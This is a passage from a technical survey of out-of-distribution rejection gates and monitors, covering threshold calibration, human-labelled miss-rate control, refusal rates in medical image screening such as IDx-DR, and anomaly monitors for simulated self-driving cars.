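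Timans and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 photographs while slowly raising the share of house numbers from zero to 100%. The test kept false alarms within the limit. Tracking the average error detected the change sooner but gave too many false alarms. They counted false rejections and misses together, so a rise in π could set off the alarm even if the valid inputs hadn't changed. To tell which has happened, an engineer could run separate tests on valid and invalid inputs.

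Small changes may go unnoticed for a long time. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer text requests only when they are confident. Reweighting can repair a change in the mix of requests, but not a change in which answers are right for the same requests, because the requests themselves look no different. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change of the second kind only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

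Once engineers know that the valid inputs have drifted, they need a new calibration set. They can draw it from recent inputs, but some of these will be invalid, which usually makes the threshold too lenient. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) warns against just deleting the inputs with the highest outlier scores. Suppose 10 of 500 recent inputs are invalid and have the highest scores, but an engineer guesses that 20 are invalid and deletes the top 20. This also removes the ten most unusual valid inputs, so the false rejection rate rises from the 5% target to 6.9%.

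Bashari and colleagues suggest that a person check the highest-scoring inputs in the calibration set, perhaps 50 of them, and delete only the invalid ones. On real datasets, this recovered much of the lost detection, especially when the target false-rejection rate was low. The method assumes that valid inputs in the calibration set match those that arrive later, so the set has to be collected after the drift. It then seems to be the way to update an outdated threshold with the least work, since a person checks 50 inputs instead of 500.

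### Controlling misses with human feedback

None of these repairs limits the miss rate. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) set the threshold to limit it in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, where "false positives" means misses.

At first the gate rejects every input, and an expert labels them all. Later, the expert labels all rejected inputs and a random 20% of accepted ones. Each invalid input found among the accepted ones counts five times, because only about one in five accepted inputs is checked. This gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate at every possible threshold. The system then chooses the most lenient threshold at which the estimate plus a margin for sampling error is at most 5%. The margin has to hold for all thresholds and all times at once, because the system keeps choosing new thresholds as data arrive.

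Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the true miss rate then stays within the limit, with a chosen probability, once enough invalid inputs have arrived. They assume independent inputs, correct labels and a fixed distribution of invalid inputs. A change in π or in the valid inputs doesn't alter the miss rate at a given threshold, so the limit should still hold under drift that makes an ordinary threshold unreliable. The false rejection rate has no such limit. If valid scores rise, the gate rejects more valid inputs, and the experts have to label them all.

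The label cost depends heavily on π. In simulations, this many inputs needed labels before the gate could accept anything:

| π | Inputs labelled | Invalid inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The method needs about 354 invalid inputs whatever the invalid rate π, so at π = 0.1% an expert would have to label about 354,000 inputs. Labelling would continue after that, because with the random checks, a gate that refuses 5% of inputs would send 24% of all inputs to an expert.

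Even these figures are optimistic, because the simulations used a smaller margin than the proven one, with constants tuned by experiment, and allowed a 20% chance of failure. With the proven margin and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the gate would need roughly 17,000 invalid inputs before accepting anything.

If the invalid inputs change, old labels make the estimate inaccurate. The system can use only the most recent labels, which lets it adapt faster but widens the margin. It can also start again from zero when it detects a change, but it must then send every input to experts for a while.

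*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method by using the labels to improve the score as well as the threshold. It trains a small network on the labelled invalid inputs and the original valid ones. With CIFAR-10 photographs as valid inputs and π at 20%, the trained score eventually accepted more valid images than a fixed score could, with the miss rate still below 5%. After a switch to a different set of invalid images, the miss rate exceeded the limit for a time. In one comparison it went further over the limit than with a fixed score, because the network had specialised in the earlier invalid images.

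The proof covers a more cautious version of the method than the one Yamada and colleagues tested, and it again assumes that the invalid inputs don't change. Yamada and colleagues leave noisy labels and covariate shift to later work. Covariate shift is a particular weakness because the method estimates false rejections from the original training data. If valid inputs drift, the method will keep choosing scores that suit the old ones, even though the experts' labels include new valid inputs that it could use.

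## Gates in medical imaging

An unusual medical image may be a mistake, such as an X-ray sent to the wrong program, or it may show the disease that a doctor most needs to find. A density-based gate can reject both, so a hospital has to plan what happens after a rejection as well as where to set the threshold. Published studies are of limited help in setting it because many report only how well a detector ranks images, not how many it rejects or misses at a fixed threshold.

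### Refuse it, retake it or show it to a doctor

Unusual inputs to a medical program fall into five broad kinds. ("Modality" means the type of imaging, such as MRI or X-ray.)

| Input | Example | Valid? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong organ or modality | A chest X-ray sent to a program for eye photographs | No | Refuse it and find the right program |
| Unusable quality | An eye photograph too dark for anyone to read | No | Refuse it at once, so that staff can retake it |
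| Artefact | A brain scan blurred by the patient's movement | If a doctor can still read it | Refuse it only if it is unreadable |
| Unfamiliar scanner | A clear brain scan from a new machine | Yes | Accept it, once tests show that the program works on that machine |
| Unseen disease | A stroke in a scan sent to a program that grades tumours | Usually not | Withhold the program's answer and show the scan to a doctor |

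Rejecting an unfamiliar scan is dangerous when it shows a disease absent from the training data. *KLIP* (2026), which describes a detector for images reconstructed by computer from incomplete measurements, notes that unfamiliar features can be small lesions, tumours or tears that are essential to the diagnosis. A gate that silently discarded such a scan would exclude from review a patient who urgently needs attention.

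Some tools are built specifically to find unfamiliar tissue. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies a distance score to tissue slides from preclinical studies. Its best detector used a threshold rule that accounts for the different classes of valid tissue instead of pooling their scores, and had an average miss rate of 0.16%. Lowering the miss rate further produced more false alarms per slide than pathologists could handle, though checking the alarms still took less work than reading every slide.

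An image can be a valid input even if it shows signs of a disease the program wasn't trained to detect. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Eleven of the 819 participants with full results had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR did not flag six of them. Their photographs were valid inputs for a retinopathy program, so a gate would have been right to accept them. About two of the six may have had glaucoma, and finding it would take another test.

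### A diffusion detector with no stated cutoff

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* uses neither likelihood nor reconstruction error. Its network estimates the noise in a noisy image, which also shows the direction in which the log-density changes fastest. The detector adds noise to an image in five steps, records the network's estimate ε at each step, and calculates

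s(x) = ‖Σₜ ε(xₜ, t)‖ᵖ + ‖Σₜ ∂ε(xₜ, t)/∂t‖ᵖ

where xₜ is the image at step t and p is 3. The first term measures the combined estimates, and the second measures how they change from step to step. Five steps take 55 milliseconds, against 940 for a diffusion model that rebuilds the image.

The detector then fits a smooth curve to the scores of held-out valid images and, much like the typicality test, flags an image whose score is rare under that curve, whether the score is low or high. However, the published rule compares the height of the curve with the valid images' scores, which are a different kind of quantity, and gives no percentile or target false rejection rate. An engineer would therefore have to choose the cutoff.

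The results are all AUROCs. The table shows their averages over six sets of medical images, first for classes absent from the training data and then for images from different datasets.

| Detector | Unseen classes | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 56.3% | 35.4% |
| Normalizing flow, typicality | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Diffusion trajectory, retrained for each set | 77.8% | 98.3% |
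| Diffusion trajectory, one pretrained model | 83.3% | 93.7% |

Glow's likelihood fails on medical images much as it does on house numbers. With COVID-19 images as the valid set, its AUROC for detecting images from other datasets was 9%, meaning that it usually assigned a higher likelihood to an irrelevant image than to a valid one.

A gate with an AUROC of 98.3% can still miss invalid inputs. The earlier example with normally distributed scores had the same AUROC, and it detected 91% of invalid inputs at a 5% false rejection rate. With an AUROC of 83.3%, the same kind of scores would detect only 39% at that rate.

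The two columns also cover different tasks. In datasets with two classes, the "unseen class" consists of the sick patients. A detector trained on healthy lungs and used to screen inputs to a pneumonia program would reject the images of patients with pneumonia. It would be detecting disease, so the results for other datasets are more relevant to a rejection gate.

### A flow that refuses two-thirds of valid scans

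*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) calculates likelihood from a classifier's features instead of from pixels. Its flow takes features from all five stages of the network. The classifier stays the same, which is useful in hospitals because regulators may have approved one particular version of a program.

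In the harder of two tests, the classifier graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from MRI scans of adults. The valid test set contained 155 scans, 80 of them from a hospital in Bern that supplied no training data. Lotfi and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector caught 95% of the unfamiliar scans, then measured the share of valid scans it rejected. They call this share FPR@95, although in other benchmarks that name refers to a miss rate.

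When all the unfamiliar scans were pooled, the detector rejected 105 of 155 valid scans (67.7%). The next-best two methods rejected 76% to 77%. If 1% of incoming scans were invalid, only about 1.4% of the scans the detector rejected at this setting would be invalid.

The results for individual types show which ones are difficult. Each row has its own threshold, and an uninformative score would give 95%.

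| Unfamiliar scans | Valid scans refused when the detector catches 95% |
|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 0% |
| Motion, ghosting or random noise | 0% |
| CT scans of the head | 3.9% |
| MRI with a contrast agent | 15.5% |
| FLAIR, another type of MRI | 48.4% |
| Altered brightness curve | 67.7% |
| Gliomas in children | 71.6% |
| Stroke | 82.6% |
| Healthy adults | 83.9% |
| Gliomas in patients from sub-Saharan Africa | 85.2% |
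| Reduced resolution | 90.3% |

The row for African patients should be read differently from the others, because a scan is valid if a radiologist can see the tumour, and a gate should accept it. Lotfi and colleagues describe the result as a weakness to improve, but improving it would mean rejecting more of these patients' scans. Holding those scans back would be right only if the classifier made more mistakes on them, which would have to be measured separately.

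A hospital could not use any of these thresholds, because finding them requires the unfamiliar test scans. A conformal threshold needs only valid scans, but the study set aside just 20 for validation. With a 5% target, the actual false rejection rate would vary across validation sets of that size with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points.

The second test used small images from abdominal CT scans, and the pooled figure was 36.3%. The detector separated skin, blood and eye images from the valid ones perfectly. It performed worst on CT images of the same organs from another angle. At the threshold that caught 95% of the front-facing views, it also rejected 61% of the valid images.

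### Simple gates for irrelevant images

A hospital may not need a generative model to reject images of the wrong organ or modality, since these are easy to recognise. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared a neural network with a set of decision trees that used 39 simple measurements of each image. Two of the most useful measurements were how round the picture was and whether its corners were dark. At the lowest resolution, the trees classified 99.9% of the external test images correctly and took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

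Both classifiers reject an image when its estimated probability of being a fundus photograph is below a fixed threshold of 0.5. The study reports accuracy and AUROC instead of separate error rates.

Accuracy is a poor measure of false rejections here because 96% of the external images were invalid, so a gate that rejected every image would be 96% accurate. The trees' lowest external accuracy, 98.5%, corresponds to about 229 errors. If all of them were rejections of valid photographs, of which there were 597, the false rejection rate would be 38%. Even 99.9% accuracy allows a false rejection rate of up to about 2.6%. The real rates may be much lower, but they can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

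### Good detectors notice the scanner

A clear scan from a new machine is valid, so its scores should ideally look like those of familiar scans, giving an AUROC of 50% between the two groups. Gutbrod and colleagues measured this AUROC but counted a high value as a success. The table compares four of their 24 detectors. Its miss rates are averaged over unfamiliar but related images from three medical fields, at a false rejection rate of 5%.

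| Detector | Average miss rate | AUROC, tissue slides from other scanners | AUROC, brain scans with changed acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 12% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 51% | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 63% | 58.0% | 98.8% |
| Highest softmax probability | 92% | 53.4% | 37.0% |

The detector with the fewest misses is also the most sensitive to changes in equipment. The brain scans in the last column came either from a scanner model absent from the training data or from another type of MRI. The detector's average AUROC of 100% on these scans means that practically every scan in both groups scored above every familiar one. A threshold that rejects 5% of familiar scans would therefore reject nearly all scans from the new scanner model.

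Differences in equipment also explain much of this detector's success. On tissue slides, it separated a different cell type almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory had changed too, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the early layers of the network, which the other detectors don't use, respond to basic colours and edges. The 12% miss rate is optimistic for new kinds of input, because the detector used examples of unfamiliar images to learn how to weight its layers.

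A classifier can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. When a network identified a grasping tool in surgical video, its confidence averaged 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs.

Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) measured false alarms directly in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*. They trained six detectors on about 3,000 healthy brain scans from six scanners. Some detectors used reconstruction error and others used features. The detectors mark suspicious voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, so the false alarm rates are the share of healthy tissue wrongly marked, not the share of scans rejected.

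Frotscher and colleagues set each threshold at the value that gave the highest Dice score (the F-measure for voxels) on 92 validation scans, then applied it to three sets of scans from healthy people. False alarm rates differed widely between the sets. They were generally lowest on a set that resembled the training data and highest on 139 scans from older-style 1.5-tesla machines at three sites. Those scans had lower image quality, and the training data contained few 1.5-tesla scans. The sites also scanned different people, so magnet strength may not explain the whole difference.

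In another healthy group, all six detectors marked more normal tissue as abnormal in older people and in men. A clinic that kept the same scanner but began treating older patients could therefore see more false alarms.

Collecting more scans of the same kind may not help much. When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training set to 3% of its size, most detectors performed almost as well. They suggest thresholds that depend on the scanner, scanning protocol or patient group.

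### Unreadable eye photographs in trials and clinics

The best field data on refusals come from eye screening, where programs check whether a photograph is good enough before they look for retinopathy. IDx-DR, for instance, has separate detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and the visible area of the retina. Because these checks measure image quality rather than density, the data show what happens when a busy clinic uses a refusal threshold, but not how well a density score would work there.

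In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of 852 participants (3.9%). Staff at ten primary care offices could retake the photographs, and they used eye drops to widen the pupils when the first attempts failed.

Google tested its own screening program in Thailand, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). According to *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the study, the program rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of which nurses had taken in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour. This is a share of images, whereas the trial figure counts people after retakes, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how much worse the clinics did.

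*AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) provides a closer comparison. It reports results from IDx-DR at seven Stanford clinics, where the system rejected 446 of 1,222 visits (36.5%), although staff could repeat the photographs up to four times. IDx-DR rejects all four photographs from a visit if one is inadequate.

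Other studies had people judge the photographs. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested programs in northern India before putting one into a community health centre (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*). *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* used smartphone photographs in Dominica.

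| Setting | Unit | Judge | Refused or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR trial | Participants | Program | 3.9% |
| IDx-DR at Stanford clinics | Visits | Program | 36.5% |
| Google's program in Thai clinics | Images | Program | More than 20% |
| India, validation study | Eyes | People | 3.2% |
| India, health centre | Eyes | People | 7.3% |
| Dominica | Participants, at least one eye | Person | 12.2% |

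The first three rows give the total share of inputs rejected, which includes false rejections. The last three give figures closer to π, the share of inputs that are invalid. In India, π more than doubled between validation and use, although the sites, camera operators and human judges also changed.

At Stanford, most of the refusals seem to have been false rejections. When retina specialists read the refused photographs, the share of visits with readable photographs rose to 95.6%, so the specialists could read roughly 390 of the 446 refused sets. If every set a specialist could read counts as valid, IDx-DR refused about a third of valid inputs, and only about 12% of its refusals were correct. Some of the other refusals may still have been sensible, since a specialist can interpret a dim photograph that the program would misread.

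The main reason may be that Stanford's clinics did not use eye drops, while 23.6% of participants in the original trial needed them before IDx-DR could give a result. If the trial had also refused those people, its refusal rate would have been about 27% instead of 3.9%.

Experts disagree about which photographs are readable. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of photographs that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* reports 81 patients for whom IDx-DR gave no result, though at least one of three doctors did. In every case, at least one doctor could not grade the full set, so the program was rejecting borderline photographs.

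The program at the Indian health centre had the opposite problem. It accepted 46 of the 50 eyes that people judged unreadable, a miss rate of 92%, and rejected no readable ones. About 7% of the eyes it accepted were unreadable. A hospital that tracked only false rejections would have found no errors.

### What a refusal costs the patient

In Thailand, patients whose photographs failed the check had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photographs, and they were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

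Patients who are referred may also never be examined. Of 64 people whom the Indian programme referred, mostly because of signs of disease, only 9 are known to have seen an eye doctor. Many of those who gave a reason for not going said it was harvest season. At Stanford, patients who had an in-person examination waited a median of 53 days.

Skipping the referral would be risky, because an unreadable photograph can be a sign of eye disease. Of the 50 eyes in India with unreadable photographs, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 participants the system refused had retinopathy that needed attention, a slightly higher share than among the other participants.

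Having a person read the refused images reduces the number of patients referred for image quality alone. At Stanford, this would have spared most of the patients whose images were refused such a referral, and specialists would have needed to read 446 sets of photographs instead of 1,222.

### How regulators count refusals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR partly based on the trial. IDx-DR had to exceed 85% sensitivity, the share of people with significant retinopathy whom it identified, and 82.5% specificity, the share of people without significant retinopathy whom it cleared. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated both using only participants who received an answer and reported refusals separately.

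Leaving refusals out of the sensitivity calculation can make a program that refuses difficult images look more accurate than it is. IDx-DR identified 173 of the 198 people with significant retinopathy whose images it accepted, or 87.4%. If the ten refused people with retinopathy count as missed, the figure falls to 83.2%, below the 85% target. If they count as found, because a refusal leads to an eye examination, it rises to 88.0%. The fairer figure depends on whether refused patients reach an eye doctor.

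The authorisation defines valid patients as well as valid images. It covers adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A clear photograph from a patient with known retinopathy would pass any image gate, so staff have to check the medical record.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on a device's performance after its release, but it covers all medical devices and sets no numerical limit on refusals. For a program with a gate, useful monitoring would include the refusal rate at each site and human readings of some refused and accepted images. The refusal rate would have revealed the problem at Stanford, but the one in India was found only because people had read the accepted photographs.

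## Gates in autonomous driving

A self-driving car's camera produces a stream of images, and the software can't stop for a person to review each one. The gate therefore works as a monitor that scores every frame. If the scores stay high, it raises an alarm that makes the car slow down, stop or call for help. Researchers have tested such monitors mostly in simulators, and mostly by checking whether an alarm came before a crash, not whether the images were invalid.

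### From frames to alarms

When a camera records ten frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, which makes a false rejection rate per frame hard to interpret. Suppose a gate rejects 5% of valid frames and raises an alarm if it rejects any frame in a three-second window of 30 frames. If the frames were independent, 79% of valid windows would contain an alarm, compared with only 5% if all 30 frames were identical. The rate for real footage lies between these two figures, so engineers have to measure false alarms over the same windows in which the car will act on them.

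Most driving monitors also smooth the scores. Stocco and colleagues, whose SelfOracle monitor sets its threshold by fitting a gamma curve, compare the threshold with an average of the last k reconstruction errors:

ēₜ = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ eₜ₋ᵢ

Suppose normal frames have an error of 0.04, the threshold is 0.056 and the average covers the last k = 10 frames. A single odd frame with an error of 0.15 raises the average only to 0.051, so no alarm sounds. If fog raises every error to 0.08, the average crosses the threshold after five frames, or half a second. A larger k would prevent false alarms from larger isolated spikes but further delay the alarm in fog.

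Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, try to give earlier warning by forecasting a VAE's errors. They fit a trend to the recent errors, extend it a few frames ahead, and raise an alarm if several predicted errors exceed the threshold. Forecasting further ahead gives an earlier but less certain warning.

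A late alarm is useless, so the test needs a deadline. In the SelfOracle evaluation, an alarm counts as correct only if it falls in a three-second window that ends more than four seconds before the car crashes or leaves the road. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 54 metres in those four seconds.

### SelfOracle's 72 simulated runs

Stocco and colleagues used Udacity's driving simulator, with three tracks and three neural networks that steer from camera images: DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. They trained the networks and SelfOracle's autoencoders on sunny laps. Each network then drove two laps of each track in each of eight conditions, for 72 runs in total. The conditions were sunshine, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each of the three kinds of weather. The weather grew stronger and weaker over 60 seconds, so a single lap included both mild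 and severe conditions.

The table shows results for the VAE version. "Precision" here is the share of alarms in altered conditions that came before a misbehaviour (a collision or a departure from the road).

| Target false-alarm rate | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Misbehaviours predicted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% | 28% |
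| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% | 32% |

These rates are based on misbehaviour instead of invalid input, so they differ from the false rejection and detection rates used for other gates. An alarm counts as false whenever the car doesn't misbehave. This agrees with human judgement of the images when the car drives safely through light rain, but not when the fog is too thick for anyone to see the road and the car stays on it by luck, because rejecting those frames would be correct.

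The choice of autoencoder mattered more than one would expect from the overall scores. A recurrent network, which predicts each frame from the frames before it, had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, slightly ahead of the VAE, but it predicted only 10% of misbehaviours at the 5% setting. A simple autoencoder with one hidden layer predicted 72% at that setting, close to the VAE's result.

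SelfOracle seemed to predict misbehaviour almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the event. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because the altered conditions lasted throughout each run. Rain that was already falling may have triggered an early alarm, whether or not the car was about to leave the road.

### Precision when misbehaviour is rare

At the 5% setting, 526 of the 9,175 evaluated windows in altered conditions (5.7%) came before a misbehaviour, so precision was only 28% even though the monitor predicted 77% of misbehaviours.

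The results for Chauffeur show how strongly precision depends on this rate. Of the three driving networks, Chauffeur had the highest share of misbehaviours predicted (81%) and the lowest false-alarm rate in altered conditions (9.6%), but also the lowest precision (20%, compared with about 33% for DAVE-2 and 32% for Epoch). Chauffeur drove better than the other two, and only 2.9% of its windows came before a misbehaviour, compared with about 8% of theirs, so fewer alarms could be correct.

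The next table gives precision recalculated with Bayes' rule, assuming that 0.1% of windows come before a misbehaviour. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows.

| Target | Conditions | False alarms per hour | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Normal | 55 | 1.6% |
| 5% | Altered | about 140 | 0.6% |
| 1% | Normal | 2.4 | 22% |
| 1% | Altered | about 60 | 1.1% |

Even 0.1% would mean more than one misbehaviour an hour, which is very poor driving. If a car misbehaved once in 1,000 hours of normal driving, the 1% setting would give about 2,400 false alarms in that time and have a 56% chance of predicting the misbehaviour.

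The study's false alarm counts also don't show how long the alarms lasted. Stocco and colleagues count a continuous false alarm once and leave out its later windows, because the car would already be responding. One of their other autoencoders raised no alarms at the 1% setting, so its results include all 16,242 normal windows in altered conditions. The VAE's results at the 5% setting include only 8,649, and the 7,593 missing windows are evidently continuations of earlier false alarms.

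Adding back the normal windows in altered conditions raises the false alarm rate considerably. The VAE's alarm was on during 53% of these windows at the 5% setting and 31% at the 1% setting. At the 5% setting, this amounts to about 76 separate false alarms an hour, each lasting about 25 seconds, which fits weather that came and went over a minute.

Counting a long alarm once is reasonable for estimating how often the car would have to respond, but misleading for measuring how well the alarm predicts misbehaviours. An alarm that is on 53% of the time would coincide with about 53% of misbehaviours by chance, so 77% is a much weaker result than the published false-alarm rate of 11.9% makes it appear. SelfOracle detected unfamiliar weather, and the cars crashed somewhat more often in the weather it rated most unfamiliar.

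### From warning to braking

SelfOracle analysed recordings, so its alarms never affected the driving. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) connected a similar autoencoder monitor to the simulated car. When the reconstruction error rose too high, the car slowed, braked or left autonomous mode. DeepGuard predicted 93% of misbehaviours with Chauffeur, 83% with DAVE-2 and 80% with Epoch, and its responses prevented 89% of those it predicted. If that 89% applies equally to all three networks, DeepGuard prevented between 71% and 83% of all misbehaviours, depending on the network.

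Maguire and colleagues also use the reconstruction error to choose the response. Their system tries different actions and favours those that make the error fall or rise more slowly, on the theory that familiar surroundings are safer. In a simulator, it found a way to avoid unfamiliar obstacles in under two seconds. However, a low error doesn't guarantee that a scene is safe.

### A conformal monitor for emergency braking

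*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) combines a VAE with conformal p-values. In the paper's simulation, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour. One neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and another controls how hard the car brakes. Both the distance network and the VAE were trained on scenes with little or no rain. In heavier rain, the distance estimate can be wrong by several metres, and the car may hit the stopped vehicle.

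For every frame, the monitor works as follows:

1. The VAE produces N slightly different reconstructions of the frame, for example ten.
2. The monitor compares each reconstruction's error with those of 2,040 calibration images, which gives N p-values.
3. It combines the p-values into one number, M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε, which becomes large when many of them are small.
4. It keeps a running total, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ), and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold τ.

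In step 3, for example, if ε is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. The integral averages over all values of ε, so nobody has to choose one. In step 4, subtracting δ makes the total drift back to zero during normal driving, and only a lasting run of strange frames can push it past τ.

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 approaches, 92 of them with rain heavier than in training. The monitor detected the heavier rain in all 92 and raised zero to two false alarms in the other 108, depending on its settings. Detection took an average of 18 to 20 frames, just under a second, during which the car travels about 25 metres.

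The conformal guarantee covers a single p-value for a valid frame, not the alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos chose τ and δ by searching for settings with a short delay, apparently on the same 200 approaches, so the error counts are probably too low. The N p-values are also less independent than the method assumes, because they all come from one frame. In one normal approach, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the p-values dropped together until the car had passed it.

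The test is also small. With no false alarms in 108 approaches, the upper 95% limit on the false-alarm rate is 2.7% per approach. An approach lasts about seven seconds, so a rate at that limit would mean about 14 false alarms per hour of such driving. The upper 95% limit on the miss rate is 3.2%.

The monitor also has to keep up with the simulated car, which takes a new image every 50 milliseconds. On the computer used in the study, producing ten reconstructions takes 37 milliseconds and producing 20 takes 75, so the monitor would fall behind with 20.

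In another experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a steering network. The monitor correctly flagged unfamiliar images in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so treating each alarm as a crash prediction would have been wrong in about a third of the runs. A follow-up paper, *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021), scores the network's output together with its input, which gives the monitor some information about what the network will do with an image.

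### Asking several drivers instead

The strongest challengers to SelfOracle monitor the driving network itself. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares SelfOracle with *deep ensembles*, groups of driving networks trained separately on the same images. When the networks' steering angles disagree, the monitor raises an alarm. The study used 265 failures in the same simulator and checked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure. Some failures happened in severe weather, some in mild weather, and others in sunshine with a driving network that the researchers had deliberately trained badly.

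The scores below are F₃, a version of the F-measure that gives much more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms.

| Monitor | Severe weather | Mild weather | Faulty network, sunshine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye, based on attention maps | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

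The ensembles are clearly better at predicting failures overall, but SelfOracle beat the five-network ensemble in severe weather, where the images were unusual. It did worst with the faulty networks, as one would expect, since those cars failed on ordinary sunny images that a gate should accept. In those runs, it caught 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. The camera's view probably became unfamiliar only once the car was drifting off the road.

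The comparison reports each monitor at whichever threshold setting gave the best results on the test failures. This is a weakness, but the ensembles' lead is probably too large for it to explain. The five-network ensemble was also faster, at 2.5 milliseconds per image against 12.8 for SelfOracle.

### From the simulator to a small rover

Good results in a simulator may not carry over to a real camera. *MarMot* (2023) tested SelfOracle both in the Udacity simulator and on a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that followed coloured tape around an indoor track at about 0.4 metres per second. Recording failures with a full-size car would be expensive and dangerous, so the researchers used the rover, which they acknowledge is still far from a real self-driving car.

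The threshold was 10% above the highest smoothed error on a few normal laps. The rover's failures came from digital image filters, such as blur and fog, or from real changes to the track, such as covered lines, a flashlight or an obstacle.

| Monitor | Simulator, altered weather | Rover, image filters | Rover, changes to the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle with VAE | 100% | 9–10% | 10% |
| SelfOracle with convolutional autoencoder | 18% | 17–27% | 11–18% |
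| MarMot's mirror test | 54% | 35–65% | 44–56% |

*Share of recordings or failures in which the monitor raised an alarm before the vehicle left the track. Ranges cover two circuits.*

The VAE performed best in the simulator but was nearly useless on the rover, where MarMot's mirror test did better. The test flips the image left to right and checks whether the driving network steers the opposite way, so it uses the network's output, as an ensemble does.

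The VAE's AUROC fell from 90% in the simulator to between 26% and 52% on the rover. Unusual recordings often scored lower than normal ones there, so a lower threshold would not have separated them reliably. The normal recordings were longer, which gave them more chances to produce one high score and may partly explain the low AUROC.

The false-alarm results are also hard to compare. The VAE raised no false alarms on the rover's normal laps, but it raised one on 17% of the normal recordings in the simulator, even though those recordings came from its own training data. There were about ten such recordings, so 17% is fewer than two false alarms on average.

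The mirror test's sensitivity also led to false alarms on valid inputs. It raised alarms in up to half of the recordings with mild filters, which the rover could handle, while the VAE raised none. All the monitors had little time to raise an alarm, because most of the stronger changes drove the rover off the track within seconds. Requiring an alarm one or two seconds earlier sharply reduced the monitors' performance on these external changes.

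### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. One proposed design for emergency braking pairs an object detector with a VAE-based gate. If such a system ignores detections in images that the gate rejects, a strict threshold is not necessarily the cautious choice, because a false rejection can mean that the car doesn't brake for a real pedestrian.

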